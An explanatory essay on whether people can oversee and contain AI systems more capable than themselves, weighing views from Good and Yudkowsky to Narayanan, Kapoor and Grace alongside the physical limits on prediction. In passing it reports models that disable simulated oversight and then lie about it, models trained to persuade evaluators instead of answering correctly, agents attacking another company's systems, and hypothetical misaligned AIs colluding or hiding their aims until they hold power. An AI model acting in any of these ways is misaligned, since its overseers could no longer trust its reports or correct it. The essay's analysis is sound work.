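# Can humans keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves? The limits of capability, and the case for oversight and resilience

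## The dispute and its terms

The dispute is over whether people can oversee an AI system that is better than they are at nearly everything. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing wrote that people might keep intelligent machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled. Since then, some have argued that a sufficiently capable system would get past any check people put on it. Others answer that even great capability has limits, and that people have long kept authority over experts, firms and machines whose workings they did not fully understand.

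Part of the dispute comes from people confusing the meanings of "intelligence", "power" and "control". Two people who agree about what AI systems can do may still misunderstand each other when they discuss the implications.

### The terms

Capability is what a system can do when given the means to try. A model that finds a serious flaw in a bank's software when a tester hands it the code has that capability even if it never gets access to the bank's systems. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on resources, access and other people's cooperation as well as on capability. The same model gains power once the bank connects it to the payment system and lets it move money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, lists the features of a deployment that affect a system's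 power: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. Whoever deploys the model can change all of these without changing the model.

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that beat the best lawyers, chip designers and epidemiologists at their own work, and also beat every grandmaster at chess, would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not.

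An AI system is aligned if its aims match what its developers or users intend. Training can produce a system that seems aligned but isn't. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. For example, an engineer might read an agent's commands, recognise that one would wipe a customer database, and halt the run. Any one of these abilities can fail while the others remain. A complete log does not help an engineer who cannot tell a harmful command from a harmless one.

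Containment limits what a system can reach or affect, regardless of its goals. A model with read-only access to a database cannot erase the data unless the access controls have a flaw.

Alignment concerns the goals an AI system pursues, while containment limits what it can access. People often confuse the two because both are meant to keep the system from doing harm. Relying on alignment requires knowing something about the inside of the model, which is hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Relying on containment requires knowing about the accounts, permissions and network connections around the model, which engineers can inspect without first determining its goals. But containment makes a system less useful to its owner by restricting what it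 can do, and a capable system may find a hole that the engineers missed.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions have serious consequences. People usually picture a system that has copied itself to servers its developer cannot find. Bengio and colleagues call such scenarios active and distinguish them from passive ones, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control, even though no system has escaped.

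Resilience is society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. For example, a hospital facing an AI-enabled cyberattack can resist by requiring a second proof of identity at every login, absorb the attack by isolating infected machines, recover from offline backups, and adapt by reporting what happened so that other hospitals can fix the same weakness.

### From Good's machine to the present

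The British statistician I. J. Good gave the worry its standard form in a 1965 paper published the following year. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to an article on Gizmodo, writers who quote the passage almost always drop this condition. The omission matters because Good made human control depend on the machine's own help, so his account requires something like alignment before oversight is possible.

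Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the missing condition at the centre of *Superintelligence* (2014). In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said he wanted to draw attention to the idea that achieving AI's original ambition would arguably be the most important event in human history. The example most people remember from this line of thought is a machine that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns everything within reach into them, including people. This outcome requires both a goal that differs from what the makers meant and the ability to achieve it against everyone's resistance.

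Critics mainly attacked the second ingredient. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb, opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. They could describe their fear as a nuclear reaction with a known energy release. Cegłowski argued that the fear of superintelligence can't be specified in this way and is "completely inaccessible to experiment". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) highlights that line and his joke that Stephen Hawking's brilliance would not have got a cat into a carrier. Researchers have since watched models disable simulated oversight mechanisms in the laboratory and then make false statements about it, so at least some of the relevant behaviour is open to experiment.

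The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejected the picture of intelligence as a ladder on which machines climb past animals and then people, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do. He also coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thought holds back progress, when much of science has to wait for experiments. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), found these arguments unconvincing as reasons to think that machines will stay behind people, and said that machines will almost certainly surpass them eventually. Kelly also looked for any measure of AI performance that doubles at regular intervals and found none, but Bengio and colleagues have since reported one: the length of the tasks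 that AI agents can carry out on their own, which has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The psychologist Steven Pinker stated the charge most sharply, in an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* that Popular Science published as *We're told to fear robots* in 2018. He argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, and that they treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency" that can solve any problem and attain any goal. The second error takes various forms, and its plainest name is the omnipotence assumption, the often unstated premise that a sufficiently capable system can achieve any goal against any opposition. Pinker had also given another reason for calm in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and expected people to be "wielding the screwdriver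 at every stage". Progress is no longer slow, and the expectation that people would stay in control was already in dispute. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell (2016) complained that those who propose simply switching the machines off talk as if a superintelligent machine were too stupid to think of that possibility.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor revised the critics' case so that it no longer depends on slow progress. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They compare AI to electricity, expect its effects to spread over decades, and argue that people can prevent growing capability from turning into dangerous power.

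Five months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the opposite case in its starkest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says they regard loss of control as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI". One reader's *Book Review* restores the qualifications that the title leaves out: everyone dies if anyone builds it under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current techniques. Adler's review of the book singles out its comparison with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, and the craft meets the real conditions only once, when nobody can reach it to make repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be harder, since rocket scientists at least have precise engineering to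 work from.

AI systems have become much more capable since both texts. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but lacked the sustained autonomy that a loss of control would require. By May the research organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, by the looser standard of completing tasks half the time, and said that its tests could not reliably measure longer horizons. Agents doing long tasks get access to real computers, and OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that agents it was testing in July attacked the AI company Hugging Face. These systems are not superintelligent, but developers must decide now how to oversee systems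 that work faster, and for longer, than anyone can follow line by line.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that control fails against any sufficiently capable system. A system far ahead of its overseers would get around them in ways they had not foreseen, and the first serious failure would leave nobody able to learn from it. They conclude that the safe course is not to build such a system, at least with anything like present methods.

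Narayanan and Kapoor see controlling AI as an ordinary engineering and institutional task. They propose using audits, monitoring, restricted access, fail-safes and regulation, much as people do with other hazardous technologies, and they expect this to make up a growing share of human work. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

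One view is that safeguards can hold against AI systems around or somewhat above human level, but will fail at some point beyond that. On this view, people must use the controllable range to gain time, while using the controlled systems for safety research and to build stronger defences. The view fits the young field of AI control, which designs safeguards on the assumption that the model may be working against them.

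The first two positions contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because they are partly about different kinds of AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a system far beyond humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they say explicitly that their optimism depends in part on AI systems not being meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. Someone could consistently believe that a true superintelligence would be uncontrollable and that none is coming. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much more capable a system can become than its AI-assisted overseers.

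The order of events also matters to anyone who wants to gain time. According to Lawfare, the questions Yudkowsky and Soares cannot settle include what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of middle positions, and warn that mixing their worldview with its rival may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That warning has less force against the view that control works over a limited range, because this view requires only that safeguards become less reliable as the capability gap widens. The view is consistent, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows where the range ends.

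Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe from AI. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others dismiss the risk, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Four separate claims

Those two grounds for dismissing catastrophe are different, but optimists often conflate them with each other and with other claims. Numbering the claims helps keep them separate.

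1. AI is not omnipotent.
2. Humans can oversee it.
3. Humans can contain it.
4. Humanity can recover if oversight and containment both fail.

If the first claim were false, the rest would hardly be worth discussing, since an omnipotent system with hostile aims could defeat any overseer, barrier or recovery plan. That may be why critics spend so much effort on it. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that more intelligence brings "omnipotent control", and objects that markets, societies and ecosystems would push back in ways no machine could fully predict. This may well be right about markets, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require omnipotence. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, which also criticizes the argument, describes the relevant step as the claim that AI systems will gain a lot of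 power over the physical world. The argument might need only that much power, which is well short of omnipotence.

A system with limits can still be hard to oversee. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Those systems were far from omnipotent, but they only had to convince a human evaluator. Pinker argues directly from a system's limits to human control over it, using the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver, but only after it has killed the rest of the crew.

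Good oversight can exist without containment. Suppose a company gives an AI agent full administrator rights over its servers, and a competent engineer reads and judges every command before it runs and can stop any of them. If she is ill one day, or the agent words a harmful command so that it passes for routine maintenance, no other safeguard limits what the agent can do. Containment can also exist without good oversight. A model on a sealed computer may be perfectly contained while nobody can tell whether the drug design it has produced is safe.

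Successful containment is also no evidence of what would happen if it failed. A laboratory can keep a dangerous virus securely sealed in a country with no vaccine, no spare hospital beds and no plan for an outbreak. Recovery depends on stockpiles, backups and practised routines, and people who trust the containment have less reason to pay for them. Some measures exist to build resilience against harms from AI, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on whether they work.

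## Why more capability need not mean more power

The argument that people will lose control of advanced AI starts from what a system can do and ends with what it can bring about. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability will keep rising.
2. As a system's capability rises, so does its power.
3. People cannot correct a very powerful system that has the wrong aims.
4. Therefore people will lose control.

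The conclusion also depends on a usually unstated assumption that at least one very powerful system will have the wrong aims. The camps differ over which of these steps they hope to block.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw the argument as two arrows, one from capability to power and one from power to loss of control. They accept premise 1 but deny that capability automatically brings power (premise 2). By their account, people who hold the superintelligence view have little hope of keeping power from a capable system. Holders of this view accept premise 2 and rely on alignment, so that a system too powerful to correct would not need correcting. Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep premise 1 from coming true by not building the systems.

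If Premise 2 means that capability is power by itself, a small example is enough to refute it. The premise is much harder to dismiss if it means that capability tends to bring power because people give capable systems more to do.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose a company uses a model that is very good at bookkeeping and writing letters. A clerk pastes invoices into a chat window and reads the model's answers. The model has no tools, so it can affect the company only through what the clerk does after reading them. If it aimed to divert money, it would have to persuade the clerk to make the transfer.

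In March the company connects the model to its email. The model can now write to every supplier and employee in the company's name, and it can learn from old messages who approves what. It still cannot pay anyone, but if it emails the finance department to say that a supplier has changed banks, someone may send the next payment to the wrong account. Most of its new power comes from other people's trust in the company's email address.

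In June the company lets the model approve payments of up to £20,000. The model no longer needs a person's agreement for these payments, and a mistake costs money at once.

Nobody retrained the model between January and June, and it would score the same on any capability test in each month. Its power grew because the company changed what the model was connected to. The company can reverse each change, or limit its effect by requiring a second signature whenever the model pays someone new. It can do this without understanding how the model works.

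The example assumes that the model uses only the access it has been given. But a capable system may find access that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Its capability then gives it power that nobody authorized. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to premise 2 therefore depends on effective barriers as well as prudent decisions about access.

### Where human power came from

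Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks a common argument for expecting capability to bring power gets the history wrong. The argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans will dominate humans. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of the knowledge and tools that other people have accumulated, and the banks and communication networks through which they coordinate.

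Narayanan and Kapoor argue that modern people are already "superintelligent" by the standards of their distant ancestors, and that they became so through knowledge and tools. Human biology has barely changed since before people had much technology, yet people can now alter the planet's climate.

If power comes mostly from society, then a system somewhat cleverer than any person gains less power than one might expect. Grace points out that someone twice as clever as everyone else can buy a larger share of the technology everyone uses, but does not get technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann working on it. We should not expect an AI system a little better than von Neumann to out-invent an organisation of that size.

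How much people can draw from society also depends on their position in it. A president can do things that an equally clever prisoner cannot. Grace uses the term "affordances" for what society lets someone do, and notes that people may choose to grant AI systems few of them. A system that cannot own property or collect wages can do brilliant work for years without becoming any richer, because the proceeds go to its owner.

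These arguments work best against a single system near the human level, which is roughly what Grace has in mind, since she defines superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so if power comes from society, AI may be at least as well placed to get it. The Manhattan Project comparison also weakens once a developer can run many copies, as Scott Alexander argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems improve their successors until they far surpass people. But even if nothing could be much cleverer than the cleverest people, he writes, humanity would still face minds of that quality that run many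 times faster and that anyone with the hardware can mass-produce. A hundred thousand copies of a good physicist would match the Manhattan Project's headcount but would still need uranium and factories.

Grace allows for this, since she thinks the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own aims rather than their users'. If their combined capability were only slightly greater than von Neumann's, they probably could not take over the world, but they probably could if it matched that of a million human civilisations. How large an advantage they would need is a separate question.

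Grace also looks for signs that intelligence wins out in ordinary life, and finds few. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and elephants do not rule gnats. We can learn little about a superintelligence from the income figures, since clever and average people may be too alike for the comparison to matter. Grace replies that people differ a great deal in some skills, and offers chess ratings as evidence. About 2,000 points separate the best players from the worst, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is somewhere between 400 and 2,800. That range is too wide for the comparison to be strong evidence. Animals also provide a counterexample, because humans did come to dominate elephants. They did it with tools and organisation, which elephants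 could never have built. Human history suggests that individual cleverness is not enough for power, but not that capability matters little.

### People who also have AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that if people have always become more powerful by using their inventions, an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, not with an unaided person. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes art. It would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who could use an image generator. As long as developers release new capabilities as tools, people and AI systems both improve, and the gap between them may stay small even while capability rises steeply.

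Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess is an exception. A person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever move it recommends. They attribute this to speed, and they expect few important tasks to resemble chess. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole task.

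Grace gives three reasons why an agent might still beat a person with a tool. First, there may be no way to build the tool without building an agent. Second, an agent can use the final goal to guide every step, while a tool that does one part of the job cannot. Third, using a tool adds friction. Someone who can multiply large numbers in their head will do it far more often than someone who needs a calculator. Grace thinks this friction matters mainly for small, quick tasks, since the time it takes to get out a calculator hardly matters when buying a house.

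A more serious difficulty is that the tools have to work in their users' interests. If a bank uses one AI system to check another, and both have the same wrong aim, the check does not make the bank any safer. The AI Futures Project reply describes a scenario in which the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI to defend against the other's, and the two systems strike a deal. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler and more reliable systems could watch over more capable ones, which would help if the simple systems can recognise what the capable ones are doing. The comparison with AI-assisted people still assumes that at least some of the AI is trustworthy, which is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control without alignment is not especially hard.

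### Limits outside the system

Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that design better machines. Such self-improvement plays only a small part in Narayanan and Kapoor's thinking. As they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little for productivity. Better motors alone would not have changed this. Factory owners gained much only when they rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though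 the cost of failing to modernise it is enormous. Some limits outside an AI system are physical or computational and would bind any intelligence. Others are laws, contracts, habits and unwritten knowledge.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point to a different kind of limit, which is that people want incompatible things. Their paper *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with markets and bureaucracies. All three organise relations among people by reducing a complicated world to summaries that people can use, and these summaries always leave things out. A market reduces the making of a loaf to its price, and a census reduces a household to a few categories. A large language model does something similar to a vast body of text.

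They dispute the idea that a sufficiently advanced AI could replace a civil service and carry out a leader's wishes without loss. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to balance the needs of the armed forces against those of civilians. More calculation would not have settled how many refrigerators a tank was worth. Someone has to set that exchange rate before a system can optimise, and setting it is a political decision. A very capable AI could propose a rate and a government could impose it, but the people who lost out would still object, and the government would need the means to overrule them.

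Farrell and Shalizi also expect people to adapt to whatever system is judging them. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the owners of grain elevators learned to blend good grain with poor grain so that the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain. If senior Chinese officials asked a language model to assess their subordinates, the subordinates would have a strong reason to shape the documents that the model reads. Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to know which side would gain. They think it is more useful to ask which people AI makes more powerful. Farrell says in an earlier newsletter essay, *Understanding AI as a social technology*, that powerful technologies spread slowly because people fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

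They go further and call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This challenges the unstated assumption about wrong aims, but it is the weaker part of their case. Developers now run models as agents that pursue a goal for hours, and such an agent can do serious damage if the goal is badly chosen, whether or not it has motives in any human sense.

Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech combines both lines of attack in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Mueller had already set out his case in a white paper, which the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) summarises. He blames the fear of AGI on three mistaken assumptions:

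- that a machine can have a general intelligence at all;
- that machines have humanlike goals, desires and an urge to preserve themselves;
- that superior calculating power would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions.

The last of these, the omnipotence assumption, is the most extreme form of premise 2. Mueller is right that calculation alone doesn't give a machine control of a port or a parliament. But the pessimists' argument doesn't require omnipotence, because a system with limited power could still have enough to stop people from correcting it.

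In response to the argument from outside limits, Alexander expects AI companies to use superintelligent systems to get past such obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. His answer has force where the obstacle is someone's decision, because people can change their minds. A capable system may be good at persuading a minister to change a planning rule, but persuasion cannot make a concrete foundation set faster.

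Narayanan and Kapoor seem partly aware of this. In the guide they write that many of the limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, so they are recommending these limits as well as describing them. If companies and governments ignore the recommendation, the description will no longer be true. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's loop.

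### Whether superintelligence makes sense

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, granted so far, that superintelligence is possible. They consider it either an incoherent concept or an impossibility. Like Kelly, they doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and they add that nobody has a good definition of it that applies across species.

Alexander answers by citing *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a not entirely serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size has no single scale either. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a man, and in some sense a man standing on a train is larger than the train. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Alexander says, Mozart was certainly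 cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

This answers the objection that superintelligence is too vague a concept, because a concept can have clear cases at both extremes even if the cases between them are unclear. The concept also does not require a single scale of intelligence, since we can compare a system with the best people on each cognitive task and check whether it is far better at nearly all of them.

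The claim that superintelligence is impossible is harder to settle. Alexander sees no reason to think that human ability lies near the maximum. He argues that evolution on the African savanna did not select for the best possible forecasters, and that people in every field keep beating records that once looked final. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never said biology sets the ceiling, and that they do not believe a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. In their view, people improve as their data, training and tools improve, and AI is one of those tools.

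Both sides therefore appeal to the same fact, that human performance keeps rising. Alexander takes it as evidence that the present human level is not a ceiling, while Narayanan and Kapoor take it as evidence that people will improve along with their machines. We cannot settle this disagreement with arguments about evolution. It depends on whether a person working with AI still contributes something the AI lacks or, as in chess, adds nothing. This may vary by task, and Narayanan and Kapoor have made testable predictions about two, forecasting and persuasion.

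This dispute matters less than its intensity suggests. When Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about loss of control, they say it is irrelevant whether the systems are humanlike or superhuman. A system could be dangerous because it is fast and cheap and has unrestricted access to a company's accounts, even if nobody would call it a superintelligence.

### Capability attracts access

The kitchen-equipment company connected the model to its email in March because the January answers were good, and let it make payments in June because the emails had caused no trouble. No one would have given payment authority to a model that couldn't add. Competition can also push companies to give models more access. If a competitor's model settles invoices in seconds for almost nothing, a company that limits its own model to a chat window has to pay a clerk to do the same work slowly. So although Premise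 2 is false as a claim about machines, people may still give more power to more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow this process. They looked at about fifty uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Institutions have had good reason to be careful. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

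In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander says that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors began using AI before their hospitals approved a system, and one study found that 76% of them used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that the use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone gave it consequential decisions. Alexander's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

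These figures count users, and people can use a system without giving it any authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still writes the prescription, so her position is roughly that of the clerk in January. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The surveys evidently covered different things, and neither measured how often doctors let the machine decide. They also date from a period when most people used AI through a chat window. They are good evidence that people use AI more as it becomes more capable, but much weaker evidence that they give it more authority.

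Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies that hand over too much control to AI to lose business, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the main companies, came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. But car crashes happen in public, and a regulator can take the cars off the road the next day. Grace adds that AI systems make unattractive employees, since nobody can be sure what their values are. If a system is only slightly better than a person with good tools, an employer who cares about trust will choose the person.

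These checks work against systems that perform badly, but do much less against a system that performs well and has the wrong aims. If the model in the example behaved perfectly until it could move enough money, it would pass every review the company held, and each pass would be a reason to give it more power. An employer who took Grace's point seriously would hold back anyway, but would have to give up savings to guard against a fault nobody had seen. Some employers will do that, but competition makes it likely that others won't.

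People have already given great power to corporations, which are capable agents whose goals differ somewhat from humanity's. Grace rewrites the whole argument for AI risk with the word "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that it works almost as well. Corporations can do things no individual can, and they seek power. Governments have let them own property, sign contracts and hire many lawyers, largely because they are so useful. Corporations cause serious problems, but people have mostly kept those problems within bounds. Grace says that if AI would turn out differently, the argument has to explain why.

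One possible difference between corporations and AI systems is that corporations consist of people. A corporation can't do much without employees, who may refuse an order, leak a document or go home. An AI system that does the employees' work removes that check, so the comparison with corporations weakens as AI does more of the work. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

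## Limits on any intelligence: prediction, computation and experiment

People can repeal a law or rebuild a factory under pressure, so limits of that kind may not last. Other limits come from physics and mathematics and would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a human. If these limits are strict enough, the omnipotence assumption is false however capable AI systems become.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, argues that on some tasks greater intelligence can improve performance very little, even with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics allow. Heninger and Johnson say that a superintelligence can't be much better than an adult at noughts and crosses, because the game is too easy, and that it can't be good at some kinds of prediction, because they are too hard. They question the idea,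 described by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, that an intellect that knew every force and the place of every atom would see the future as plainly as the past. If the world worked like that, more intelligence would always bring more foresight.

### Errors that grow

Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023) describes a ball bouncing among three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the disks stand 5 cm apart. If two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, leave at slightly different angles, and drift apart until they reach the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least 5, which is twice the gap between the disks divided by the radius. The distance is at least 25 times as large after two bounces and at least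 244 million times as large after twelve. By then, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, so one ball may miss a disk that the other hits in the centre.

No launcher can place the ball much more precisely than that, because quantum mechanics makes its speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. A cleverer player might build a better camera and launcher, but nobody who only launches the ball and watches can predict its path much beyond twelve bounces.

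Physicists call a system chaotic when small errors in it grow exponentially. If an error starts at d₀ and grows at a rate L, then after a time t it has reached d₀ × e^(Lt). A forecast stays useful until the error reaches D, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which that happens gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/L) × ln(D/d₀)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of d₀, large improvements in measurement extend it only slightly. A thousandfold better measurement divides d₀ by 1,000, which adds 6.9/L to the horizon. If errors double every two days, L is about 0.35 per day and the gain is about 20 days. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. In Heninger's pinball game, each such improvement adds about four bounces. Intelligence can help a forecaster build better instruments and so reduce d₀, but a forecaster who only observes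 the system cannot change L.

Averages are often easier to predict than particular events. We can predict that January in Paris will be colder than July, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people can, though in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely for long. This is much less certain than the pinball result, and a lot of manipulation relies on averages anyway, as when a fraudster sends a million emails without needing to know who will reply.

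### Why better measurement helps weather forecasters less

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that the atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good their instruments. The formula includes no such limit. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains the reasoning. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. The small errors eventually spread to the whole storm. So when forecasters remove the larger errors, the smaller ones that remain grow more quickly.

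Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Even infinitely many halvings would bring the total to only 14 days. In Lorenz's words, the range of prediction "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Forecasts could extend past the limit only if the initial measurement had no error at all. Palmer added that nobody knew whether the limit is a strict mathematical property of the equations of fluid motion.

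Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, simulated how better measurement would affect weather forecasts. They took 12 real weather situations and reduced the initial uncertainty in steps, down to a thousandth of its current level. According to *The limits of weather forecasting*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, they confirmed that there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, and forecasters would reach it by reducing the initial uncertainty by 80 to 90 percent. Craig and Selz's slides, *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, put the limit only about one week beyond what forecasters can do now. By comparison, if storm errors simply kept doubling every three days, a thousandfold better measurement would add 30 days. An AI system could gain the extra week, but after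 a roughly tenfold improvement in measurement, even much better measurement would hardly help.

A more recent result seems to put the limit much further away. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes how researchers used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past weather, which kept the forecasts accurate for at least 33 days. The gains were smaller when they used the same starting conditions in a different model, Pangu-Weather. The result shows that such starting conditions exist for these models, but not that anyone could find them before the weather happens. AI models may also misrepresent how quickly small errors grow. Palmer describes a test in which Selz and Craig divided the initial error by 1,000. The small errors then grew rapidly in physics-based models, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but not in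 Pangu-Weather. The usual figure of two weeks may be too low, but 33 days would still be a very short horizon for an intellect like Laplace's.

### Searches that double

Suppose a company has to decide which of 60 warehouses to open. Each can be open or closed, so there are 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 37 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in 13 days. But if the company then considered ten more sites, there would be 1,024 times as many combinations, and the faster computer would need about 37 years again. When each yes-or-no choice doubles the search, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more choices in the same time.

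Many planning problems are what computer scientists call NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most experts believe none exists. If they are right, a superintelligence won't find one either.

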